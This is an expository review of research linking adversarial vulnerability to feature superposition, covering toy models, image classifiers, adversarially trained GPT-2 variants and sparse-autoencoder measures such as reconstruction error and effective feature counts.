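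The same overlaps do little harm on ordinary inputs because features are sparse. Suppose each of the 100 other features is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the rest, and has strength 1 when present. On average, one is present and adds 0.1 to the target's reading. The network can also learn a negative bias b and pass the reading through ReLU(fₜ · h + b). With b = −0.4, a false reading requires at least five of the 100 features at once, which happens on about one input in 300.

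An attacker can use combinations of features that natural inputs almost never contain. Raising all 100 features by 0.05, a twentieth of their full strength, adds 0.5 to the reading, which is enough to overcome the bias. A more negative bias would stop this particular attack, but it would also suppress the target when the target is present but weak, and a slightly larger perturbation would overcome the new bias too.

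Gorton and Lewis (2025) make this argument in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They point out a parallel in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse signal from few measurements. Its guarantees hold with high probability for random signals, but not for signals an adversary chooses. They also argue that the damage can grow from layer to layer, because the false activations in one layer are inputs to the next and an attacker can choose them to interfere there as well.

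More training data would not necessarily help. Elhage and colleagues note that superposition can remain the best solution even with unlimited data, because training rewards good performance on typical inputs, which rarely contain the harmful combinations of features.

### The first toy models

Elhage and colleagues first tested the idea on the small networks in which they had demonstrated superposition. Such a network compresses a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then tries to restore it:

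x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each row of the matrix WᵀW shows how much every input feature contributes to one restored feature. Without superposition, the first row is (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, it is something like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), so an attacker can also alter the first restored feature by changing the other input features.

Their attacks had an L2 budget of 10% of the average input's length. Attacks that followed the gradient worked poorly on very sparse data, because the output units were at zero 99% of the time and provided no gradient. The researchers therefore calculated the best attack on each feature directly from the weights and kept the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

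The L2 formula suggests why overlapping features might make a network vulnerable. When all directions have length 1, 1 + Σgᵢ² measures how many features effectively share the target's dimension. The attacker's gain on the reading is the square root of this sum, so the squared error, which these networks minimise, grows in proportion to the sum itself.

Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much of this applies to practical networks, and they said that other explanations of adversarial examples are compelling. But they also noted that a strong version of the hypothesis would explain a lot. Robust networks should be less accurate, because they would have to give up superposition and represent fewer features, and they should be easier to interpret. Attacks should transfer between networks if the training data largely determines which features overlap.

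Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with a more conventional attack, a single gradient step after adding a little noise. They trained 30 networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, varying how often each feature was present from 100% of inputs down to 10%. Rarer features increase superposition, and vulnerability again rose with superposition. When they used the original attack, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99.

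The rise in vulnerability was clearly interrupted once, at a level of sparsity where these networks arrange their features in antipodal pairs, with two features pointing in exactly opposite directions along one dimension. Vulnerability dropped there, even though superposition did not. Gorton and Lewis do not explain the drop. One plausible reason is that each feature in a pair overlaps only with the other, and the overlap is negative. The presence of one feature can then only lower the other's reading, and ReLU sets any result below zero to zero. Whatever the cause, two networks with similar numbers of features per dimension can differ in vulnerability because their features overlap in different patterns.

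Both experiments controlled superposition indirectly, by making the data sparser, which also changed the inputs that the researchers attacked. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should have worked against their result, because sparser inputs activate fewer output units for an attacker to exploit. Their argument is reasonable, but it would be better to change only the overlaps.

### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

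Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a task whose correct answer they could always calculate. The input contains numbers that represent evidence for k classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network has to compress the input into a bottleneck of m dimensions, with m smaller than k, so the directions for the classes must overlap. It still gets more than 95% of answers right. After each attack, the researchers recalculated the correct answer and counted the attack as successful only if the network's answer had changed and the correct one had not.

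In the simplest version there is one input number per class. The bottleneck computes h = Wx, where column i of W is the direction vᵢ for class i. The network scores each class by taking a dot product between h and a direction that, after training, nearly matches vᵢ. To change the answer from class j to class k, an attacker has to raise the difference between their scores, (vₖ − vⱼ) · h. A perturbation δ moves h by Wδ, so it changes that difference by

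(vₖ − vⱼ) · Wδ = δ · Wᵀ(vₖ − vⱼ)

For a δ of fixed length, this dot product is largest when δ points in the same direction as the vector on the right. The best L2 attack is therefore

δ ∝ Wᵀ(vₖ − vⱼ), which means δᵢ ∝ vᵢ · (vₖ − vⱼ)

The attack changes the evidence for class i according to how class i's direction overlaps with the difference between the other two.

Stevinson and colleagues illustrate this with three classes in two dimensions. Let v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1), and consider an attack that changes the answer from class 1 to class 2. If v₃ = (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the other two, then v₃ · (v₂ − v₁) = 0 and the best attack does not change the evidence for class 3. If v₃ = (0.71, −0.71), the dot product is −1.41. The attack then lowers the evidence for class 3 more than the evidence for class 1, although class 3 is irrelevant to which of the other two has more evidence. With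 the same budget, the attacker can now change the difference in scores by 2 instead of 1.41. Both networks represent three classes in two dimensions, so counting features per dimension would not distinguish them.

The researchers then ran PGD, the standard multi-step attack, and compared its perturbations with those given by the formula. Their cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about zero for random directions. Adding ReLU and biases to the two larger networks did not change these figures. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, produced a similarity of 0.55 on the largest network.

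This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) says that the formula alone does not establish superposition as the source of vulnerability. The formula is the gradient of the difference in scores for any linear network. Without overlap, it reduces to raising the evidence for class k and lowering the evidence for class j. Since PGD follows gradients, it should find roughly this direction whether or not the features overlap.

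The experiments that removed the overlap are more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any perturbation size tested. Any perturbation large enough to change the network's answer also changed the correct answer. Stevinson and colleagues also tested a network in which they kept one class's direction perpendicular to the others, while the others still overlapped. Attacks between the other classes then did not change the evidence for that class, as the formula predicts.

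*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the first of these tests changes the network's width relative to the number of classes, so it doesn't show what would happen in a network of fixed width if only the overlap disappeared. No experiment could show that, because m dimensions have room for only m perpendicular directions. Researchers can, however, vary the width and the number of classes separately. The table gives the percentage of inputs that Stevinson and colleagues' networks still classified correctly under attack.

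| Classes per dimension | Bottleneck of 2 dimensions (%) | Bottleneck of 5 dimensions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 (2 classes) | 92.0 (5 classes) |
| 2 | 75.8 (4 classes) | 87.2 (10 classes) |
| 3 | 31.0 (6 classes) | 59.0 (15 classes) |
| 4 | 11.1 (8 classes) | 33.5 (20 classes) |

Accuracy under attack falls steadily down each column as the number of classes rises. The added classes are unlikely to explain the drop just by making the task harder, because accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions but 11.1% with eight classes in two. The width of the bottleneck also matters, as well as the ratio of classes to dimensions. Once classes outnumber dimensions, the wider bottleneck does better at the same ratio.

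### Why an attack on one network may fool another

Attackers can often use an adversarial example built with one network to fool another that somebody else trained. This would be surprising if perturbations exploited random quirks of a network's weights. The formula offers an explanation because it depends only on the angles between directions. Rotating all the directions together changes every weight but leaves each vᵢ · (vₖ − vⱼ) the same, so two networks with the same arrangement of features have the same best attacks.

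Stevinson and colleagues tested this by varying how the input numbers occurred together. When the numbers were independent, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their classes differently, and an attack built for one network succeeded on another only 5% of the time. When the classes came in pairs that were active together, training tended to make the two directions in a pair perpendicular but left the rest of the arrangement free to vary, and 33% of attacks transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to be active together, this pattern almost completely determined the arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

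The networks differed only in their random starting points, so this is an easy case. Attackers also transfer adversarial examples between networks with different architectures, and the experiment doesn't show that those networks share an arrangement of features.

### Image classifiers with a bottleneck

In an ordinary image classifier, researchers don't know the true features or their directions. Stevinson and colleagues avoided this problem by studying only the last step, where the score for each class is the dot product of the final activation and a known direction. They trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, and inserted a bottleneck just before that step. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the bottleneck had 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions.

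For each successful attack, they then compared two lists of numbers, each with one entry per class. The first list contained the effect of the pixel changes on each class's score, estimated from the gradient. The second contained the overlap between each class's direction and the difference between the target's direction and the original class's. They excluded the target and original classes because any successful attack raises the target's score and lowers the original's. In one attack that changed the network's classification from truck to car, the perturbation also raised the score for ship and lowered the score for horse, as the overlaps predicted.

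| Bottleneck dimensions | Average overlap between class directions | Correlation between the two lists | Accuracy without attack (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1 | 13.8 |

The correlation rose as the bottleneck narrowed, and the same trend appeared on three other image collections and in two other types of network. Even without a bottleneck, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79 when stronger weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6.

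Some of this correlation comes from using a two-dimensional bottleneck, where two numbers describe any movement and determine its effect on all ten classes. An attack that moves an image from truck to car therefore has little freedom in how it affects the other eight classes. The high correlations show that the overlaps shape an attack's side effects, but they don't show that the overlaps make the attack possible.

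The last column of the table is more relevant to that question. The average overlap fell by about four fifths between the narrowest bottleneck and the widest, but accuracy under attack hardly changed. Of the images that each network classified correctly without an attack, the network with the widest bottleneck still classified about 15% correctly under attack, compared with 20% for the narrowest. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that vulnerability is not a general weakness of small networks. As the bottleneck narrowed, accuracy on images with blur, noise and other ordinary damage fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, in step with accuracy on clean images, whereas accuracy under attack was low at every width. Their conclusion is fair, but the figures also show that reducing the overlap between class directions did not make these classifiers robust. The result doesn't refute the general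 hypothesis, because earlier layers probably contain plenty of superposition that the experiment did not change. It does mean that the strong causal evidence still comes from toy networks.

Separately trained networks do not always develop the same overlaps. Classifiers trained only on CIFAR-10 developed much the same pattern each time, with similar classes such as cat and dog close together. Networks pretrained on 14 million other images reached close to 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and their class directions were about equally spaced, in an order that varied at random between runs. If shared overlaps at this step explain why attacks transfer between networks, attacks should transfer less well between the pretrained networks.

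### Vulnerability without overlap

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. For example, a classifier with a single feature has no overlapping features, but it can still be vulnerable. Suppose it scores an image of 10,000 pixel values by taking the dot product with a vector of length 1 whose entries are all 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who changes every pixel value by 0.01, each in the harmful direction, shifts the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift it by about 0.01. If the two classes' scores differ by less than 1, the attack changes the classifier's answer.

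Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave essentially this explanation in 2014, when they introduced the fast gradient sign method. A roughly linear network adds up many small changes, and an image has thousands of pixels that can be changed. The arithmetic is the same as in the example with 101 features, except that the small contributions come from pixels instead of overlapping features. Stevinson and colleagues describe their account as a refinement in which linearity lets the small changes accumulate and the overlaps determine which directions are sensitive. The refinement adds nothing for the single-feature classifier, which has a sensitive direction without any overlaps.

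### Is the weakness in the data?

Another influential explanation attributes the vulnerability to the training data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) argued that images contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the correct label but that a tiny perturbation can change. For example, a faint texture might distinguish cats from dogs in almost every photograph, even though people never notice it. Training rewards accuracy, so a network learns to use the texture, and an attacker can then change it without people noticing.

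In the best-known experiment from "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", researchers altered images so that an existing network would mistake them for another class, then relabelled each image with that wrong class. The new labels looked wrong to a person, but a new network trained on these images learned to classify ordinary, unaltered images correctly. The perturbations must therefore have contained real information about the classes rather than meaningless noise.

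Gorton and Lewis, whose title is a reply to that paper, suggest that a perturbation contains a mixture of useful features that interfere with one another. The toy formula is compatible with this. Its entry for the target class is vₖ · (vₖ − vⱼ), which is positive when the directions differ and have equal length. The best attack then always adds some genuine evidence for the target, which a second network could learn from. But Gorton and Lewis offer their idea as an interpretation, and they did not test it by running the relabelling experiment on networks with known superposition.

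The two accounts differ on what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues treat the faint texture as fragile in itself, so every network that relies on it will be vulnerable. For Stevinson and colleagues, the same texture could be safe in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that decide the answer. Their toy task favours the second view, because widening the bottleneck removed the successful attacks without changing the kind of data. However, the task contains no faint, easily changed patterns like those Ilyas and colleagues had in mind, so it can't show that such patterns are harmless.

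The two explanations also differ on whether a network must lose accuracy to become robust. If the vulnerability comes from the data, a robust network of any size has to ignore information that would have made it more accurate. If it comes from overlap, a network with enough room for all its features could keep that information and still be robust. Larger networks do tend to be more robust, but only slightly. Stevinson and colleagues reply that larger networks also represent more features, so the overlap need not shrink as they grow. This is plausible, but it makes the overlap hypothesis harder to test using size alone.

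Both accounts can be partly right. A network may learn fragile patterns because they are predictive, and then store them in directions that overlap with those of other features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) supports this combination. It reports that the features a network drops during adversarial training interfere more, on average, than those it keeps. It also reports that in synthetic data with known features, the dropped features were exactly the non-robust ones.

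### Explanations from geometry

A third group of explanations concerns the shape of the boundary between classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argued in 2016 that this boundary is nearly flat close to the data, so the smallest successful perturbation is almost perpendicular to it. Others have argued that vulnerability follows from the large number of dimensions in an image, or that attacks push images away from the region where natural images lie.

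Most of this fits with superposition. In the toy network, vₖ − vⱼ is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between classes j and k, so the formula gives the same shortest route and also shows that the arrangement of the features determines its direction. Stevinson and colleagues also expect their attacks to leave the region of natural images, because the attacks activate features in combinations that natural images don't contain. The superposition explanation conflicts with the claim that high dimensionality is enough to make a classifier vulnerable. If that claim is true, removing the overlap from a real network would leave it vulnerable, much like the single-feature classifier with 10,000 pixels.

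The direct way to settle these disputes would be to change the amount of superposition throughout a practical network and see whether its robustness changes. Gorton and Lewis say they have no method for doing this, so in real networks they could only test whether making a network more robust reduces superposition. They found that adversarial training did reduce it, whereas Bereska and colleagues found that the effect depends on how difficult the task is relative to the network's capacity.

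## Can a sparse autoencoder measure how vulnerable a network is?

If overlapping features make a network vulnerable, a network that resists attacks should have less overlap, as Elhage and colleagues predicted. Nobody can check this directly in a practical network, because its true features are unknown. Researchers have instead trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary and adversarially trained networks and compared either the reconstruction error or an estimate of how many features a layer uses. If either measure reliably tracked robustness, it could help researchers find a network's weak layers and explain why they are weak.

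### Adversarial training in toy networks

Gorton and Lewis began with toy networks, in which they could measure superposition exactly. They trained new networks of the same design as before, giving equal weight to ordinary and attacked inputs. The attacks had an L2 budget of 10% of the input's length. The adversarially trained networks were less vulnerable than ordinary networks trained on equally sparse data, and they represented fewer features per dimension. The average overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary networks as in the adversarially trained ones.

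This experiment avoids a weakness of the earlier ones, which increased superposition by making the data sparser. Here the data stayed the same and only the training changed. But the experiment tests the causal link in the opposite direction, by changing robustness and observing superposition. Adversarial training could reduce superposition and make the networks more robust without the reduction in superposition causing the robustness.

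The robust networks were also often more robust than one would expect from their number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some patterns of overlap are safer than others.

### Reconstruction error in image classifiers

To study practical networks, Gorton and Lewis used ready-made ResNet-18 image classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs. One was trained normally, and the others were trained adversarially with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. They trained autoencoders on the outputs of each network's four main stages. Because adversarial training slightly changes the distribution of activations, they first standardised each network's activations with its own mean and standard deviation. With the number of active latents fixed at 8, 16 or 32, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately.

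Gorton and Lewis take the lower error as a sign of less superposition. When a layer represents more features, an autoencoder has more to model, and more features are likely to be active on each input. Dense overlap between features also causes errors like the one in the dog and wolf example, where the autoencoder had to either activate a latent for an absent feature or understate a feature that was present.

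The paper describes these networks as ResNet-18s but gives the widths of their four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, which are the widths of a ResNet-50, a larger network. A standard ResNet-18 has widths of 64, 128, 256 and 512. Stevinson and colleagues likewise give a final width of 512 for ResNet-18 and 2,048 for ResNet-50. Either the paper misstates the widths or the networks were not ResNet-18s. The comparison between budgets still holds if all the networks had the same architecture. However, each dictionary had eight times as many latents as its layer had dimensions, so anyone repeating the experiment needs to know whether the last dictionary had 4,096 latents or 16,384.

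### Other ways to lower the error

Gorton and Lewis write that they have no hypothesis for what else could lower the error without reducing superposition. They add that their hypothesis deserves credit for predicting a surprising result, even if someone later finds another explanation. Giving it that credit is reasonable, but at least two other explanations are plausible.

One possibility is that adversarial training concentrates a layer's activity in fewer directions, which can lower an autoencoder's error even if superposition doesn't change. For example, suppose two layers each have four features in perpendicular directions, so neither has superposition. On a typical input, the squared strengths of the features are 1, 1, 1 and 1 in the first layer and 2.5, 1, 0.4 and 0.1 in the second, and both sets add up to 4. An autoencoder that keeps the two strongest features loses 2, or 50% of the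 total, in the first layer but only 0.5, or 12.5%, in the second. Standardising the activations corrects for their overall size but doesn't remove this difference when the features are spread across many neurons.

Reconstruction error may also be lower because fewer features are active at once. An autoencoder limited to eight latents will reconstruct a layer with ten active features better than one with thirty, even if the feature directions overlap equally in both. In the toy networks, rarer features led to more superposition. A change that makes features rarer could therefore lower the reconstruction error while superposition stays the same or increases.

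Older studies support the idea that robust networks use simpler representations. *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) observed that adversarial training produces sparse and low-rank weights, which carry information along relatively few directions. *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness* (2020) tested image classifiers on simplified copies of images that kept only the strongest patterns. Robust networks were less accurate than ordinary ones on the full images but over 20% more accurate on the simplified copies. Both results could occur without any change in how features overlap.

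### A controlled comparison in a language model

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) provides a more detailed test. Elimadi continued training GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, in seven ways on the same billion tokens in the same order. One version had ordinary training, and the other six had adversarial training against PGD attacks on the vectors that represent each token. The attack budgets were 5%, 7.5% or 10% of those vectors' average length, and the attacked inputs had a weight of 0.2 or 0.5 in the training loss.

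Elimadi then trained three autoencoders on the same layer of each version, each with 12,288 latents and a different random start. The table lists the versions from most to least vulnerable, measured by how much the attack raised the model's prediction loss. The fourth column counts the latents active at the relevant words in a task where the model has to choose the correct one of two names. The last column, calculated without an autoencoder, is higher when the layer's variance is concentrated in fewer directions.

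| Budget and weight | Vulnerability | Reconstruction error | Latents active on the task | Concentration of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.642 | 1.1528 | 1,601 | 0.923 |
| 5%, 0.2 | 0.655 | 1.1315 | 1,483 | 0.947 |
| 7.5%, 0.2 | 0.556 | 1.1277 | 1,408 | 0.955 |
| 10%, 0.2 | 0.495 | 1.1242 | 1,371 | 0.961 |
| 5%, 0.5 | 0.494 | 1.1432 | 1,370 | 0.964 |
| 7.5%, 0.5 | 0.413 | 1.1301 | 1,266 | 0.976 |
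| 10%, 0.5 | 0.362 | 1.1260 | 1,182 | 0.987 |

All six adversarially trained versions had a lower reconstruction error than the ordinary one, which agrees with the image results, but the difference was small. Between the first row of the table and the last, vulnerability fell by 78% and the error by about 2%. The error was also a poor guide to which of the six adversarially trained versions were more vulnerable. Its correlation with vulnerability among them was only about 0.17, and two versions with almost identical vulnerability, 0.495 and 0.494, had errors that differed by two thirds of the table's full range of errors.

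The number of active latents and the concentration of variance both put all seven versions in the right order. Elimadi argues that the change in concentration shows that the simpler representations are not an artefact of the autoencoders. The change also supports the rival explanation of Gorton and Lewis's result, because concentrated activity should be easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct whether or not the features overlap less. Researchers can calculate the concentration directly from the activations, so they may not need an autoencoder to rank these models.

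The good ordering also comes from an easy case, because all seven versions started from the same model and differed only in the strength of one kind of adversarial training. Many properties that change steadily with that strength would order them the same way. Elimadi repeated the comparison with one ordinary and one robust version trained on a different text dataset, and all the measures moved in the same direction as before.

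### Counting effective features

Bereska and colleagues take a different approach and estimate how many features a layer uses. They run many inputs through an autoencoder and add up each latent's activation. The share of latent i in the total is

pᵢ = (total activation of latent i) / (total activation of all latents)

They then calculate the entropy of these shares, H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is higher when activity is spread more evenly. The number of effective features F and the measure of superposition ψ are

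F = exp(H(p)) and ψ = F/N

where N is the number of neurons in the layer. If n latents have equal shares, F is exactly n. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the same features without interference. A ψ above 1 then means that the layer is using superposition.

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and its autoencoder has four latents, whose total activations over a set of inputs are 40, 40, 10 and 10. Their shares of the total are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, so the entropy is 1.19, F is 3.3 and ψ is 1.65. The table compares this with a more even and a less even case.

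| Shares of the four latents | F | ψ with two neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.40, 0.40, 0.10, 0.10 | 3.30 | 1.65 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.18 | 0.59 |

In the last row, ψ is 0.59, which suggests that the layer has no superposition, even though four directions in two dimensions have to overlap. The measure gives little weight to rarely used latents. That makes sense for describing how a network behaves on ordinary inputs, but it is a problem for studying attacks, because an attacker can deliberately activate features that are rare in ordinary data.

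The formula also leaves out the directions of the latents. The two networks in Stevinson and colleagues' three-class example allow different attacks, but they would have the same ψ if their latents had the same shares of activation.

Bereska and colleagues tested F on 100 toy networks that compressed 20 features into five neurons. They first measured superposition from the networks' weights, then estimated it using only an autoencoder with 40 latents. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.94. The older measure, features per dimension, also works on the toy networks' own weights, but it failed when the researchers applied it to the autoencoders' weights. These results are good evidence that F can recover the amount of superposition in simple networks, but the experiment did not test whether F predicts vulnerability.

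The value of F also depends on the autoencoder's dictionary size and sparsity penalty. Bereska and colleagues tested this on a network with 64 hidden neurons, using dictionaries of 32 to 1,024 latents. With a sparsity penalty λ of at least 0.1, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, F kept growing, which they attribute to the autoencoder splitting single features into several latents. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features entirely. They therefore recommend comparing networks only when the autoencoders have identical settings, and they advise against reading F as a literal count of features.

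### When adversarial training adds features

Bereska and colleagues used F to test whether adversarial training always reduces superposition. They trained several kinds of image classifier on handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-10). The training used PGD attacks with budgets of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per pixel value. They varied the difficulty of the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST tasks by changing the number of classes from two to ten.

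Adversarial training raised F on some tasks and lowered it on others. On two-class tasks, F rose to as much as twice its original value. On ten-class tasks, it fell by up to 60%, with the largest drops in the early layers. On three-class tasks, it often rose with weak adversarial training and fell with stronger training. The results shifted further towards reduction when the networks classified clothing, which is harder to classify than digits.

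Wider networks were more likely to gain features. Networks with a single hidden layer of eight units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes. Bereska and colleagues conclude that whether a network gains or loses features depends on how demanding the task is relative to the network's capacity. A network can add features that help it resist attacks if it has spare capacity, but otherwise it has to drop some.

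In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, both effects appeared at once. Adversarial training cut F by up to 50% in the early layers, left it stable in the middle and raised it up to fourfold in the deep layers. In a version of the network a quarter as wide, F no longer rose in the deep layers and fell less in the early ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest that early layers respond to fine details that an attacker can easily change, while deep layers respond to more meaningful content, which a network can safely represent in more detail. They did not test this explanation.

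The attacks behind the CIFAR-10 results are also open to doubt. The smallest nonzero training budget, 0.1, is about three times the largest that Stevinson and colleagues used on the same dataset. But the attack took only ten steps of 2/255, so it could move a pixel value at most 0.078 from its starting point. Unless each attack began at a random point, the budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would all have produced the same attack. Bereska and colleagues also report changes in F without giving each network's accuracy under attack, so readers can't check whether the networks that gained features became as robust as those that lost them.

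### Which features do robust networks drop?

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, an earlier paper by Elimadi, examines which features disappear in cases where adversarial training reduces their number. It uses the same toy design as Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features and 20 dimensions. When the features were identically distributed, adversarially trained networks dropped more of them than ordinary networks did. This result partly reflects the experiment's design, because Elimadi chose a range of sparsity in which it consistently happened.

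Elimadi also used data in which the robust features were chosen in advance. The 30 robust features had strengths of up to 6, and the 70 non-robust ones had strengths of up to 0.2. At all four levels of sparsity, the adversarially trained network kept the 30 robust features and dropped the other 70. At the two highest levels, the ordinary network kept all 100, so the weak features were worth representing without attacks.

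The way Elimadi built the data makes this outcome much less surprising. The attacker's L2 budget was 10% of the average input length. When each feature is absent from 80% of inputs, about six strong features are present at a time, which makes the average input about 13 units long and the budget about 1.3. The attacker can therefore change a weak feature by more than six times its maximum strength, but a strong feature by only about a quarter of its usual strength. Keeping a weak feature gives the network very little useful information and lets the attacker cause a large error.

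In real images, the difference between robust and non-robust features may be much less clear. The data-based account of adversarial examples also concerns patterns that predict a label, whereas these toy networks have no labels and are trained only to reconstruct their input. Elimadi acknowledges that the constructed features are an approximation. The experiment shows that adversarial training can reduce superposition by removing fragile features, but not that it does so in practical classifiers.

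The paper's other finding is weaker evidence. It is that the dropped features interfere more than the ones the network keeps. Elimadi counted a feature as dropped when its vector had shrunk to a length below 0.01, and rescaled the vectors before comparing them. The direction of such a short vector may be close to arbitrary.

### Can the results be reconciled?

The capacity explanation fits most of the findings. The toy networks had to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions, ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and a language model has to predict text on almost any subject. These tasks are all demanding, so the number of features should fall. The increases that Bereska and colleagues found came mainly from easy tasks and wide networks.

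But nobody worked out how demanding these tasks were relative to each network's capacity before seeing the results. The ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 lost features in some layers and gained them in others, which a single ratio of task demand to capacity for the whole network can't explain. A stricter test would choose networks expected to fall on either side of the dividing line and predict whether each layer would gain or lose features.

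The two statistics could also give conflicting results for the same network. Reconstruction error with a fixed number of latents depends heavily on how many features are active at once, while F depends on how evenly a network uses its features over many inputs. If adversarial training led a network to use a wider variety of features but fewer at a time, F could rise while the error fell. Applying both measures to the same networks, which neither paper does, would show whether the results of Gorton and Lewis really conflict with those of Bereska and colleagues.

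The increase in F contradicts the simple prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition. Bereska and colleagues describe it as also contradicting the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability, but it is weaker evidence against that hypothesis, because a network could gain features and still become more robust if the features were arranged more safely. F would not reflect that improvement because it ignores the overlaps between directions. However, if superposition can rise or fall as a network becomes robust, supporters of the hypothesis need to specify which overlaps matter before they look at the results.

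### Predicting the robustness of a new network

None of these studies tests whether an autoencoder can predict the robustness of an unfamiliar network. Gorton and Lewis compared networks that differed in training budget, and Elimadi compared seven versions of one model. A user with a new network would have to compare it with others of different widths, architectures and training methods, which the evidence suggests would be much harder.

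In the toy classifiers of Stevinson and colleagues, networks with the same number of classes per dimension differed in robustness when their widths differed. In their image classifiers, accuracy under attack hardly changed as the overlap between class directions fell, so even an autoencoder that measured those overlaps perfectly would have revealed little about how robust the classifiers were.

A simpler representation can also accompany lower robustness. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with increasingly strong penalties that encouraged it to use fewer neurons. Accuracy under attack fell from 38.3% without the penalty to 11.1% with the strongest one. An autoencoder would probably reconstruct the sparser network's activations with less error, so a user relying on reconstruction error might well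 judge that network more robust.

F has similar problems. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout, a common training method that randomly switches off neurons, reduced F by up to half in small networks. A low F in an unfamiliar network could therefore come from dropout, adversarial training, limited capacity or an unsuitable autoencoder.

Statistics that don't use an autoencoder have broader support. *Complexity Matters* (2024) examined many image classifiers, most of them common in production, and found a nearly linear relationship between robustness and effective dimensionality, a measure of a model's complexity. Models with lower effective dimensionality were more robust, and adversarial training reduced it. An autoencoder would have to predict accuracy under attack better than such a measure does, on networks not used to develop the method. It would also have to justify the computation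 it requires, because Elimadi trained each autoencoder on activations from 300 million tokens, whereas anyone with access to a network's gradients can estimate its vulnerability directly by running PGD.

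## Can sparse latents reveal that an image has been adversarially altered?

An autoencoder that can't rank networks by robustness might still help recognise individual attacks. An attack changes a network's activations enough to change its answer, so the latents may change too. Researchers have looked at how many latents are active on an attacked image and which ones.

### How many latents an attack activates

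If attacks work through interference, they should activate features that the image doesn't contain, and these false activations should build up from layer to layer. Gorton and Lewis tested this in a ResNet-18 image classifier by comparing L0, the number of active latents, on clean images and on images attacked with one-step FGSM or multi-step PGD. Each average in the table comes from 100,000 images.

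| Part of the network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

FGSM raises the count by 28% at the first convolution but by less than 2% at the last stage. PGD raises it by 12% at the first convolution and by 179% at the last stage. The original graph of these results exaggerated the gap between clean and attacked images because of a bug in the plotting code, which Gorton and Lewis corrected in September 2025.

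Averages alone don't show whether the count can identify a single attacked image, because the count also varies among clean images. The standard errors in the paper imply that the count at the last stage has a standard deviation of about 21 across clean images and 36 across PGD images. If the counts are spread fairly evenly around their averages, a threshold of 200 would separate almost all the PGD images from the clean ones. The same threshold would miss nearly every FGSM image, because FGSM shifts the average by only a tenth of a standard deviation. FGSM images are easier to detect at stage 1, where the shift is about one and a half standard deviations, but their counts still overlap with those of clean images.

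Gorton and Lewis suggest that PGD's many steps let it exploit interference that has accumulated by the deeper layers. The result fits their prediction, but it could also arise because PGD usually keeps raising the loss after the network's answer has changed. This may produce unusually large activations at the last stage, which could switch on more latents. Random noise of the same size, or an attack that stops as soon as the answer changes, would have been a useful comparison.

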